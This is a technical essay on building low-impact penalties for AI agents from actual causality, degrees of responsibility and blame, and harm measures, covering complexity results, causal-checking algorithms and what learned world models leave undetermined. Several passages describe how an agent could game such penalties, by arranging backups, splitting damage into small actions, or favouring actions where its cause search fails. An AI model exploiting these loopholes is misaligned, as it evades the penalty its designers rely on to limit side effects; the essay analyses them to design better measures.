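Under an inaction baseline, one reliable backup reduces an agent's penalty to zero. A penalty based on the degree of responsibility narrows this loophole but doesn't close it. Under the second rule, one ball behind the arm halves the penalty for the swing, and nine balls cut it to a tenth. Under the first and third rules, balls that arrive too late don't change the penalty, but balls that strike at the same moment as the arm reduce it. If nine balls strike at that moment, the swing's degree of responsibility is 1/10 under all three rules.

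In the Arbital example of two AIs that each stand ready to do the other's work, the one that acts would have degree 1 by the first rule and 1/2 by the second, while the but-for test gives 0. If an agent builds its own backups, the designer can treat the agent's whole course of action as one variable and compare it with never having acted. Without any action there would have been no backups, so the agent is a but-for cause with degree 1. This doesn't help with backups that somebody else provides.

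An agent might also lower its degree of responsibility by splitting the damage across many small actions, so that more variables would have to change to avert the outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) introduces a family of measures under which this doesn't work. The measures also account for how many causes the agent takes part in. The paper proposes two further properties for definitions of causation and finds that the 2015 definition often violates them in simulations of a card game. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees after correcting these violations was 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. Du and Chen deal with splitting by merging messages from the same author that appear together in a cause.

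Degrees of responsibility for an outcome need not add up to 1. If two sources were each enough to cause a fire, each gets 1/2, but if both were needed, each gets 1. If a designer penalizes several agents for one outcome, the penalties can therefore add up to more than the damage. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. The shares then add up to the total, and an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing. But the shares depend on how we define a contribution. If we look only at which combinations of swing and ball break the vase, the two are interchangeable, so the ball that never touched the vase gets 1/2, the same as the arm that smashed it.

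### Do people grade responsibility this way?

The evidence from psychology is mixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, in which Chockler and Halpern's account predicted better than competing models how people allocated responsibility within groups. Later work by the same researchers with Ro'i Zultan, which Halpern cites, suggests that people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation where the event would have been decisive, a factor the simple count ignores.

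A newer study by Saxena and colleagues (2026) is less favorable. It compared human judgments with formal models of causal attribution in situations where several agents make a sequence of decisions. *HANSARD* reports that the study found no formal measure that consistently matched people's judgments, so its own design leaves the final verdict to humans. This result counts for more than the earlier success because sequences of decisions by several agents are closer than a single vote to what an impact measure would have to grade.

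Part of the mismatch may come from what people mean by responsibility. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues) models these judgments as a combination of what an action reveals about the person and how much it contributed to the outcome. A penalty on side effects needs only the second, so it could differ from human judgments of responsibility and still be reasonable.

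### Blame as an expected degree

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know the equations and the context. For an agent that is still deciding what to do, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility:

Σ Pr(M, u) · dr(M, u)

The sum runs over every combination of model M and context u that the agent considers possible before it acts. Pr(M, u) is the agent's probability for that combination, and dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility the action would have for the outcome if the agent took it.

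Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a ball is in flight. If there is no ball, the swing is a but-for cause with degree 1. If there is one, the degree is 1/2 by the second counting rule. The degree of blame for the broken vase is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85

The penalty is 0.7 under the but-for test, because the swing counts as a cause only when there is no ball, and 1 under the first counting rule. The three penalties are close because a ball is unlikely. If the robot were certain of a ball, the but-for penalty would be 0, the penalty under the first counting rule would be 1, and the remaining penalty would be 1/2.

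Chockler and Halpern work through a similar case, in which Suzy considers four situations equally likely. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if the bottle is already broken, 1/2 if both rocks hit at once, 1 if her rock arrives first, and 1 if Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. If we disallow the world where Billy's accurate rock misses, her degree of responsibility when her rock arrives first falls to 1/2, and her blame also falls to 1/2.

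An agent's degree of blame can be very different from its degree of responsibility. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, while each has degree of blame 1/10. If a marksman wrongly believes that his rifle holds blanks, he can have degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0.

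This dependence on beliefs is a weakness in a penalty that an agent computes for itself. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given the doctor's beliefs, the blame for a patient's death is 0. Halpern notes that the formula works equally well with the beliefs the doctor should have had, which a court might consider, or with the beliefs the doctor holds after the death. But an agent choosing an action has to use the beliefs it has beforehand, so if its world model leaves out a side effect entirely, the penalty for that side effect is zero. The designer could compute the penalty with a better-informed second model, but would need someone to build it.

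### Which outcomes count

The formulas so far need someone to name the outcome, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions allow it to be any combination of statements about the variables. The vase model's five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible settings. Each distinct outcome corresponds to the set of settings in which it is true, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, outcomes. Half of them are true in the actual setting. A penalty that added up all the true outcomes the swing caused would count the same broken vase a very large number of times.

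We could restrict the list to single variables at their actual values. The swing would then count as a cause of three outcomes: the arm hit the vase, the ball didn't, and the vase broke. The robot would be penalized three times for one broken vase, and four times if the designer added a variable for shards on the floor. The weights w(φ) have to correct for this, so they also depend on the choice of variables.

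The agent also causes the result it was told to produce. A robot that moves a box across the room is a but-for cause of the box being there. Leaving this result in the sum can distort the choice between plans, because plans that complete the task don't all incur the same penalty for it. Under the second counting rule, the robot could halve this part of its penalty by having another robot stand by to deliver the box if the first one failed. It is better to give the result a weight of zero, which the designer can do because the reward function already specifies it. The agent is still penalized for the means and the consequences, such as breaking the eggs for an omelette and somebody eating it. The task reward has to outweigh these penalties, as with existing impact penalties.

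A penalty on everything the agent causes would also penalize omissions. Suppose the robot could have caught the ball but stood still, and the ball broke the vase. Standing still is then a but-for cause of the breakage, so the robot would be penalized for it. Such a penalty would push the robot to prevent whatever it could, which is the opposite of low impact. One solution is to test only whether doing nothing would have prevented the outcome, rather than whether any other action would have. Doing nothing then has no penalty, but the designer has to decide what counts as doing nothing, as with the inaction baseline.

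### Harm measured against a default utility

Research on harm handles several of these problems by counting only outcomes that are bad for someone. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from a structural causal model with an outcome variable O. It adds a utility u(o) for each value o of O, and a *default utility* d. An outcome can count as harm only if its utility is below d.

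They also make the 2015 definition contrastive, so that it applies to statements such as "swinging *rather than* staying still caused the vase to be broken *rather than* whole." If the agent does x, the outcome is o, and doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to x′ and o′ is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The harm the action caused is the largest such value over all alternatives x′ and o′. If the causal statement holds for no alternative, the harm is 0.

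Suppose a whole vase has utility 10, a broken one has utility 0, and the default is 10. With CH frozen at 0 as before, swinging rather than staying still caused the vase to be broken rather than whole. The harm is 10 whether or not there is a ball behind the arm. If the robot catches the ball, the vase is whole, its utility isn't below the default, and the harm is 0. The robot that lays a sheet over the carpet before painting also causes no harm, even though the 2015 definition counts the sheet as a cause of the clean carpet. The harm also differs between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred, provided the utilities differ.

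The result depends heavily on the default d. The smash counts as a harm of 4 if the modeler sets d to 4, but as no harm if the modeler sets d to 0 on the grounds that a vase in the path of a ball would have broken anyway.

Errors in the causal verdict also carry over into the harm. The 2015 definition counts the robot at the valve as a cause of the flood whichever pipe it chooses, so the robot does the full harm either way. Beckers and colleagues' stricter version requires that the actual outcome be no better than the one x′ would have produced, but this makes no difference because the two floods are equally bad. If two robots smash a vase simultaneously, each with enough force to break it alone, neither swing by itself is a cause under the 2015 definition, so the pair does a harm of 10 and each robot does 0. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account works with other definitions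 of causation, and with the 2005 definition each robot would do a harm of 10. The formula leaves out the degree of responsibility, so a designer who wanted to divide the harm would have to multiply it by that degree.

### Harm measured against inaction

Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed a different measure, *counterfactual harm*. As Beckers and colleagues describe it, this measure uses the but-for test and takes the outcome without treatment as its default. Beckers and colleagues compare the two measures on an example from Richens, Beard and Thompson. An untreated disease kills 50% of patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, yet doctors prefer the first.

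| Share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens, Beard and Thompson | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers, Chockler and Halpern | 16% | 20% |

On the first measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms the half of its victims who would have survived without it.

We can reconstruct the second row if the two treatments work independently of each other. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients dead, and Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those, or 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and the 2015 definition can count it as a cause of all these deaths, even for patients the disease would have killed later. For those patients, the treatment corresponds to the arm and the disease to the ball.

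Beckers and colleagues object to the but-for test, to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, and to using the untreated outcome as the default. The second and third objections are reasonable in medicine, where a doctor who gives a worse drug than the one on the shelf has arguably harmed the patient. For an impact measure they are less convincing, because comparing an action with every available alternative again penalizes the agent for failing to intervene. With the utilities used above, the two measures give these results for the robot:

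| | Beckers, Chockler and Halpern | Richens, Beard and Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Causal test | 2015 definition | But-for test |
| Alternatives considered | Every other action | Doing nothing |
| Default | A utility the modeler sets | The outcome of doing nothing |
| Robot smashes the vase ahead of the ball | 10 | 0 |
| Robot catches the ball | 0 | 0 |
| Robot could catch the ball but stands still | 10 | 0 |

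Counterfactual harm is close to an inaction baseline that ignores improvements. It no longer penalizes the rescue, but it still lets the robot smash a doomed vase without penalty. A mixed version could use the 2015 definition as the causal test and doing nothing as the only alternative. It would give penalties of 10, 0 and 0, which seem right for an impact measure.

Both measures need a causal model detailed enough to work out what would have happened otherwise, and both need a utility for every outcome. Beckers and colleagues' measure also needs a default utility, a set of alternative actions and a search for variables to freeze. Requiring utilities is a problem because a designer who had a complete utility function could put it in the reward and would have much less need for a penalty. One possible compromise is to use the causal test only to choose the baseline. The penalty would then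 use an existing deviation measure, such as relative reachability, to compare what happened with the witness world, where the arm stays still and the ball misses. This needs no utilities, but someone still has to specify which outcome to test.

When outcomes are uncertain and several people are affected, the designer also has to decide how to add up the harms. Beckers and colleagues argue that summing expected harm over everyone can give unacceptable answers. For example, a policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm, but people judge the two differently. People also object more to a policy that harms 1,000 people if those people all belong to one disadvantaged group than if they were picked by chance. One proposal the paper discusses is to apply a weighting function to each person's probability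 of harm before summing. But people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes treat them as zero, so observed behavior doesn't determine which function to use. Treating small probabilities as zero would be dangerous for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. A thousand actions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something, would incur no penalty, although on average they would break one thing.

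## The cost of checking a cause: proofs and running times

An agent with a causal model of the vase can apply the but-for test by running the model once more with its arm held still. The Halpern–Pearl definitions also require a search for the variables to hold fixed. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has 18 besides the action and the outcome. Under the 2015 definition, the agent can either freeze each of these at its actual value or let it follow its equation, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets to try for one action and one outcome. With 40 variables there are about 2.7 × 10¹¹. A computer that solved the equations a million times a second would need about a quarter of a second for the smaller model and about three days for the larger one.

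The earlier definitions allow more contingencies. Under the 2001 definition, each of the 18 variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, so there are 3¹⁸ contingencies. The 2005 definition also requires the outcome to still occur under every partial version of the contingency, which can add 2¹⁸ checks per contingency.

| Test for a single-variable cause | Combinations, 20 variables | Combinations, 40 variables |
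|---|---|---|
| But-for | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 definition | 262,144 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 2001 definition | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2005 definition | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁹ |

A search can stop at the first witness, so it must check every combination only when the action is not a cause. This will be the case for most pairs of actions and outcomes, but an agent can skip any pair with no path of influence between them.

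### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the input. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Checking a single-variable cause under the 2015 definition is in NP because the witness is such a proof. Given the frozen variables and the alternative value, one run of the model confirms the verdict.

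A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP.

The other definitions need classes above NP. In *Σ₂P*, a "yes" still has a short proof, but checking the proof can itself involve a condition of the form "for every". The 2001 and 2005 definitions have this form because they require a contingency under which the outcome holds for every way of resetting certain variables. *D₁P* covers questions that combine an NP condition with a condition for which a "no" has a short proof. Halpern gives the example of deciding whether the largest group of mutually connected points in a network has exactly k members, which requires showing a group of that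 size and ruling out a larger one. Checking a joint cause under the 2015 definition is similar, because it requires finding a witness and showing that no smaller set would suffice. *D₂P* is the same combination with Σ₂P in place of NP.

The results below come from several papers. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) settled the complexity of the 2005 version. Each problem is complete for its class, which means it is among the hardest problems in that class.

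| Definition | Single-variable cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, yes-or-no variables only | NP | NP (causes are always single) |
| 2001, general | Σ₂P | Σ₂P (causes are always single) |
| 2005, yes-or-no variables or general | Σ₂P | D₂P |
| 2015 | NP | D₁P |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed that under the 2001 definition, the resets in AC2(b) make no difference when variables are yes-or-no, so dropping them makes causes easier to check. The 2005 definition still requires checking every part of the contingency, so the change that fixed the loaded-gun case made yes-or-no models harder to check. Halpern counts lower complexity among the advantages of the 2015 definition.

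But the D₁P result applies to checking whether a given set is a cause. Computing an impact measure that counts parts of causes requires determining whether the agent's action belongs to *any* joint cause. The obvious method is to guess the set and its witness and then confirm that no smaller set works, which places the question in Σ₂P. The question might be easier than that, but Halpern's theorem doesn't show that it is.

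### Why a cause can be as hard to find as a solution

Halpern proves that the 2015 check is NP-hard by translating *satisfiability* into it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula φ can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables X₁ to Xₙ. It is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Halpern builds a causal model with these equations:

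- X₀ = U, where U is a background variable
- Xᵢ = X₀, for each i from 1 to n
- Y = X₀ and φ

As an example of the model, suppose X₀ is a building's main switch and X₁ to Xₙ are machines that start when the switch is on. Y is an alarm that sounds if the switch is on and the pattern of running machines satisfies the rule φ. A robot leaves the switch off (U = 0), so no machine runs and the alarm is silent. The problem is to decide whether leaving the switch off is a cause of the silence.

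To test this, we set X₀ to 1. Every machine then starts, except those we freeze at their actual value of 0. Choosing which machines to freeze is the same as choosing which variables in φ are false. Some choice makes the alarm sound if and only if φ can be made true.

For example, let φ be "machine 1 or machine 2 is running, but not both". If the robot turns on the main switch, both machines start and the alarm stays silent, so leaving the switch off is not a but-for cause of the silence. If we freeze machine 1 in its off state, turning on the switch starts only machine 2 and the alarm sounds, so leaving the switch off is a cause under the 2015 definition. If φ were instead "machine 1 is running and machine 1 is not running", no choice would set off the alarm, so the robot would not be a cause.

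A program that quickly checked causes in every such model would therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem. This is a worst-case result. The difficulty comes from a single equation, since the alarm depends on all the machines at once and φ can be any formula. Many causal models have no equation like this.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone doesn't determine how long the hardest cases take. Until October 2026, the usual reason for expecting exponential time was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of satisfiability where the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic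 published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n.

The completeness results above do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. P versus NP is still open, and no polynomial-time check is known. But we can no longer reasonably say that checking a cause under the 2015 definition must take exponential time in the worst case. For yes-or-no variables, a program can write the equations as AND, OR and NOT gates and turn the check of a single-variable cause into a 3-SAT problem of about the same size. The time needed for the check then grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of gates.

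This may make no difference to an agent, because 2^o(n) describes how running time grows, not how long a model of a given size takes. If the exponent were √n, a model with 10,000 variables would still take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The refutation also helps less directly with the 2005 definition, because a faster satisfiability algorithm speeds up the check on each contingency, but the agent still has to search through the contingencies.

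### From a verdict to a number

A penalty needs a degree of causation as well as a verdict, but computing the degree takes little extra work. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues compute Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility by binary search, asking at each step whether the degree is at least some value. With 20 variables, this takes about five questions. Each question is as hard as a causal verdict, so it is a Σ₂P question for a single-variable cause under the 2005 definition. Binary search also works for the 2015 definition's counting rule when the cause is a single variable, and the questions are then NP questions.

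Computing the degree of blame requires one such calculation for each situation the agent considers possible. The calculations are independent, so they can run in parallel, but 1,000 situations still require 1,000 times as much computation as one.

Beckers and colleagues prove similar results for harm. Deciding whether an action harmed someone is in D₁P, and it is at least as hard as deciding causation under the 2015 definition. They show the second part by turning any causal question into a question about harm. They give the outcome a utility of 0 if φ is true and 1 if it is false, and set the default utility to 1. The action then causes φ exactly when it does harm. Finding the amount of harm adds little to the difficulty of deciding causation, because a program can list the possible amounts and halve the list with each question, so 1,000 possible amounts take about ten questions.

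### Models that are easier to check

Fault trees are one family of models in which checking a cause can be fast. They combine component failures using only AND and OR gates, so one failure can never prevent another. *Actual causality in fault trees* proves that checking a proposed cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the 2015 definition, although the same check is NP-complete under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

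The proof depends on two consequences of having no NOT gates. First, freezing variables never helps, because once we undo some failures, freezing another variable at its actual value can only preserve a failure that might otherwise have gone away. We can therefore leave W empty and check whether undoing the proposed cause prevents the system failure. Second, to confirm that a set is minimal, we only need to put its failures back one at a time. If some smaller set were enough, a set with just one failure missing would be enough too. A proposed cause with ten failures therefore takes eleven runs instead of a search.

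Fault trees exclude the cases that motivated the definitions. In the vase model, the ball hits if it is in flight and the arm does *not* hit first, and a fault tree can't express that negative condition. Freezing other variables at their actual values never helps show that an event is a cause in a fault tree, so a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition only if it is a but-for cause. The definition still adds joint causes, such as two failures that were each sufficient, but it can't identify a preempting cause that the but-for test misses.

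The same work shows that a worst-case result can be a poor guide to typical models. Under the 2001 definition, the search through a fault tree is hard only if an AND gate and an OR gate on the same path share an input. Only 10 of 54 real-world fault trees in a benchmark contain such a pair. The paper's algorithm for finding all causes takes time that grows as 2^k, where k is the number of these pairs among the gates that failed, so it is fast on the other 44. Under the 2015 definition, each proposed set is quick to check, but the algorithm for listing all causes can take time exponential in the number of basic failures.

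Lee and Bareinboim prove a different kind of result for productive actual causation, their definition that combines dependence with production. They bound the running time by

n² · d^O(k^L)

where n is the number of variables, d the number of values each can take, k the largest number of parents of any variable (those in its equation) and L the length of the longest path. For fixed k and L, this is polynomial in n and d. The main idea is that a witness only has to include variables that influence the path from the cause to the outcome. Everything else can be ignored, however large the model is.

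The bound rises steeply with the length of the paths. With three parents per variable and paths of five steps, up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 variables can influence the outcome, and that number appears in the exponent. The guarantee is therefore useful only for models that are very large but shallow, whereas a world model that predicts its environment step by step gets deeper with every step. Lee and Bareinboim also leave open whether their definition is harder to check than the Halpern–Pearl ones in general. They show only that a program can check it with polynomial memory, which still allows for exponential time.

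### Programs that check causes

Lee and Bareinboim timed their algorithm on random models with up to 20 yes-or-no variables, using 50 models per setting and a ten-second limit. When no variable had more than three parents, the median time at 20 variables was under one second. The longest paths in these models had between 5 and 10 steps, so the algorithm was fast well outside the range where the theorem is informative. The algorithm's advantage shrank as the number of parents grew.

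The paper's checkers for the 2015 definition and two of its rivals ran out of time beyond about 12 variables, but that may not be the limit for the 2015 definition. The program for that definition searched subsets of the variables for any joint cause that includes the event, whereas the paper's own definition covers only single-variable causes. The program also did not use a satisfiability solver, which can often rule out large groups of combinations at once.

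*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) reports that Ibrahim and co-authors first translated the Halpern–Pearl conditions into satisfiability problems for solvers in 2019. In 2020 Ibrahim and Pretschner recast the search as an optimization problem that looks for a smallest cause. Turning questions about causes into questions about formulas in effect reverses the direction of Halpern's proof. The solvers need every equation written out and work only with yes-or-no variables.

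Reyd and colleagues wanted a method without these restrictions. Their basic algorithm needs a list of variables and their values, a simulator that reports whether the outcome still occurs after an intervention, and a *heuristic*, a score for how close an intervention comes to preventing the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Try changing each variable by itself.
2. If a change prevents the outcome, record the changed variable as a cause. Of the other interventions, keep the b with the best scores.
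3. Extend each of these by one more variable, either changing it or freezing it at its actual value.
4. Repeat, skipping any intervention whose changed variables include a cause already found.

In the vase case, none of the four single changes saves the vase. If we keep three of them, we can extend them by one variable in 18 ways. One of these extensions keeps the arm still and freezes CH at 0, so the ball doesn't hit. The vase survives, and the algorithm records the swing as a cause.

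This can greatly reduce the number of simulator runs, to at most about 39,000 with 40 yes-or-no variables, b = 50 and ten rounds. But the search can miss causes, and someone has to design the heuristic for each application. Reyd and colleagues compare several heuristics but give no general method for designing one. Their second algorithm uses the causal graph, working backwards from the parents of the outcome. They prove that its exact version finds all the causes under the 2015 definition and no others. The second algorithm is usually faster than the basic one, but the basic one sometimes did better on small random models whose causes were single variables. A third algorithm, for models with chance in them, concentrates its samples on the interventions whose effect is still unclear.

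*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* presents a newer approach that uses sampling instead of searching for a single witness. It samples sets of variables to freeze and alternative values for the candidate cause, then estimates how much difference the candidate makes on average. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting graded score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. In tests limited to 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware, sampling still worked on models well beyond the size where exact enumeration became infeasible. It also agreed with actual causality in all ten checks on a small synthetic model.

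Sampling works badly when witnesses are rare, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose only one of the 262,144 sets in the 20-variable model is a witness, as can happen in Halpern's construction when φ has a single solution. If we pick sets at random with replacement, 10,000 samples have about a 4% chance of including it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 785,000 samples, three times the number needed to try every set once.

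One remedy is to try only small sets. With at most three frozen variables, a 40-variable model has 9,178 sets to try instead of 2.7 × 10¹¹. The paper reports that a limit on size loses little accuracy in its benchmark, where a witness always remains a witness when variables are added to it. But when the robot smashes a vase ahead of nine balls, every witness for the swing under the 2015 definition freezes all nine misses, so a search limited to three variables would not identify the swing as a cause. Sampling random sets of any size works better here. About one set in 1,024 includes the nine misses and leaves out the arm's hit, which is all a witness needs, so a few thousand samples would almost certainly find one. The search by Reyd and colleagues could also find one if its heuristic counted how many balls still hit.

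A missed witness is a particular problem for an impact measure because it always makes the penalty too low. If the search for a single-variable cause fails, the agent concludes that it caused nothing and sets the penalty to zero. An agent that compares many actions and picks one with a low penalty will therefore tend to pick those for which the search failed. A test that is wrong for 1% of randomly chosen actions could be wrong much more often for the actions the agent takes.

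### From a given model to a learned one

The reported limits differ so much because the programs answer different questions under different conditions.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration, 2015 definition | All equations | Whether an event is part of any cause | Over 10 seconds beyond about 12 variables |
| Search restricted to relevant variables | All equations and the graph | Whether one variable is a productive cause | Median under 1 second at 20 variables, with at most 3 parents each |
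| Satisfiability and optimization solvers | All equations, yes-or-no variables only | A verdict or a smallest cause | Exact, but only for this class of models |
| Heuristic search | A simulator and a heuristic | An approximate list of all causes | Polynomial time, can miss causes |
| Sampling | A model that can simulate counterfactuals | A graded score | Runs beyond the reach of enumeration in 60 minutes |

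None of these results transfers directly to an agent's learned world model. The exact programs start from hand-written equations in which each variable depends on a known and often short list of others. A neural network that predicts the next state usually lets every part of the state depend on every other part. The number of parents is then close to the number of variables, so Lee and Bareinboim's method loses its advantage. A solver would also need the whole network translated into a logical formula over yes-or-no variables.

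Heuristic search and sampling carry over more easily because they only require running the model and checking the result. The sampling paper applies its method to a deployed property valuation model trained on millions of data points. But that model was built as a causal model, with variables that the method can set and freeze. An agent whose world model stores its state as a long list of unlabeled numbers would first need a way to find the variable for "the ball hits the vase".

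Checking for causation also takes longer than using an inaction baseline. Suppose a learned model with 20 yes-or-no variables takes 10 milliseconds to predict what follows from an action. The inaction baseline needs one extra prediction. For the 2015 definition, the agent can test all the outcomes together, because each run gives the values of every variable. But it still has to try freezing every set of the 19 variables other than the action, which takes 524,288 runs, or about 87 minutes for one action in one context. Freezing at most three variables reduces this to 1,160 runs, or about 12 seconds. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but the agent would still do over a thousand times as much computation as for the inaction baseline.

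## What a learned world model leaves undetermined

The programs in the previous section take the causal model as given. A learning agent has to infer its model from data, and even unlimited data is not always enough to determine whether its action caused a particular outcome.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Observing* covers what we can infer about one thing from another, such as a disease from a symptom. *Intervening* covers what will happen if somebody acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. *Counterfactual* questions are about a case that is already over, such as whether the aspirin stopped the headache. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which gives these examples, also matches the levels to types of machine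 learning. It lists supervised learning under observing and multi-armed bandits, where a program learns by trying out actions, under intervening, but leaves the entry for counterfactuals blank.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In reinforcement learning it usually means a predictor of the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Such a predictor can be used to predict the effects of interventions, but the test for actual causation is counterfactual. Given what happened on one occasion, the test is about what would have happened on that same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

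*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and co-authors that in almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to questions at a higher level.

### Two levers that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows the gap between intervening and counterfactuals. A ball rolls down a chute and drops to the left or the right with equal probability. A vase stands on the left. A robot can pull a lever (X = 1) or leave it alone (X = 0), and Y = 1 means that the vase breaks. The background variable U is 1 if the ball is heading for the vase, and the robot can't see it. The lever may be dead or live:

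- Dead lever: Y = U. The lever isn't connected to anything.
- Live lever: Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Pulling the lever sends the ball to the other side.

| Ball heading for the vase (U) | Lever pulled (X) | Y if the lever is dead | Y if the lever is live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The vase breaks half the time whether or not the robot pulls the lever, no matter how often the robot experiments. Both models predict exactly this, so training a world model on the results can't show which of the two is correct.

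Suppose the robot pulls the lever and the vase breaks. If the lever is dead, U must have been 1, and the vase would have broken anyway. The pull is then not a cause under any of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions, because X has no influence on Y. If the lever is live, U must have been 0, and the vase would have survived if the robot had left the lever alone. The pull is then a but-for cause of the breakage and therefore a cause under all three definitions, even though pulling a live lever has zero average effect because it saves as many vases as it breaks.

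### How far data can narrow the answer

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can establish in such cases. They define the *probability of necessity* (PN) as the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome when the agent acts and p₀ its probability when the agent doesn't. If the agent chooses at random whether to act, then

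max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. For the lever, p₁ and p₀ are both 1/2, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. The experiment therefore does not narrow the range of PN, which is 0 for the dead lever and 1 for the live lever.

The bounds are much tighter in some other cases:

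| Case | p₁ | p₀ | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pulls the lever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Robot swings at a vase that seldom breaks otherwise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Robot does something that leaves a small risk unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Robot swings ahead of a ball that is certain to hit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent can therefore learn a lot about actions that make damage far more likely. In the last row, the data determine PN exactly, but PN is the probability of passing the but-for test, which the swing fails even though the arm broke the vase. A Halpern–Pearl verdict also requires knowing what would have happened with other variables held fixed, which these bounds don't cover.

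Tian and Pearl also show that experiments are more informative when combined with records of someone's free choices. Suppose a person who can see the ball pulls the lever half the time. If the vase breaks on every run, their formula gives PN = 1, because with a dead lever nobody could break more than half the vases. If instead the vase breaks on exactly the runs where the person pulls the lever, the formula gives PN = 0, because the person must be pulling a dead lever whenever the ball is heading for the vase. These records help only because the person can see the ball's direction and the robot can't, so they wouldn't help if chance decided the direction after the lever moved.

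### Rerunning an episode with the same luck

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) describes an algorithm for answering counterfactual questions about an agent's recorded episodes. It infers the values of the random factors from what happened, holds them fixed, changes the agent's action and runs the model again. We reached the verdicts on the two levers this way. The algorithm works only if the model specifies how the random factors affect the outcome, and the two levers differ in this respect.

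A fully deterministic model avoids the problem. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that in such a model, the answers about intervening also determine the counterfactual answers. An agent in a deterministic game can return to a saved state, act differently and see whether the damage still happens, provided the saved state includes everything that affects the outcome. A robot's record of a room leaves out most of what is going on in it, so the same recorded state and action can lead to different results.

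A programmer can also make a random simulator repeatable by fixing its *seed*, the number that determines all its random draws. Every counterfactual question then has a definite answer, but the answer depends on how the programmer wrote the simulator. One program might break the vase when the draw is 1, and another when the draw differs from the lever's position. Both produce the right frequencies, but pulling the lever changes what happens to the vase only in the second program. Fixing the seed can also introduce accidental differences between runs. If the robot's action uses an extra random draw, every later event gets a different draw, and a lamp across the room may fall over in one run and not in the other.

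Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that even a complete and correct table of transition probabilities has this problem. We can adapt their numerical example to a vase with four possible next states:

| Next state | Probability if the robot swings | Probability if it stays still |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | 25% | 0% |
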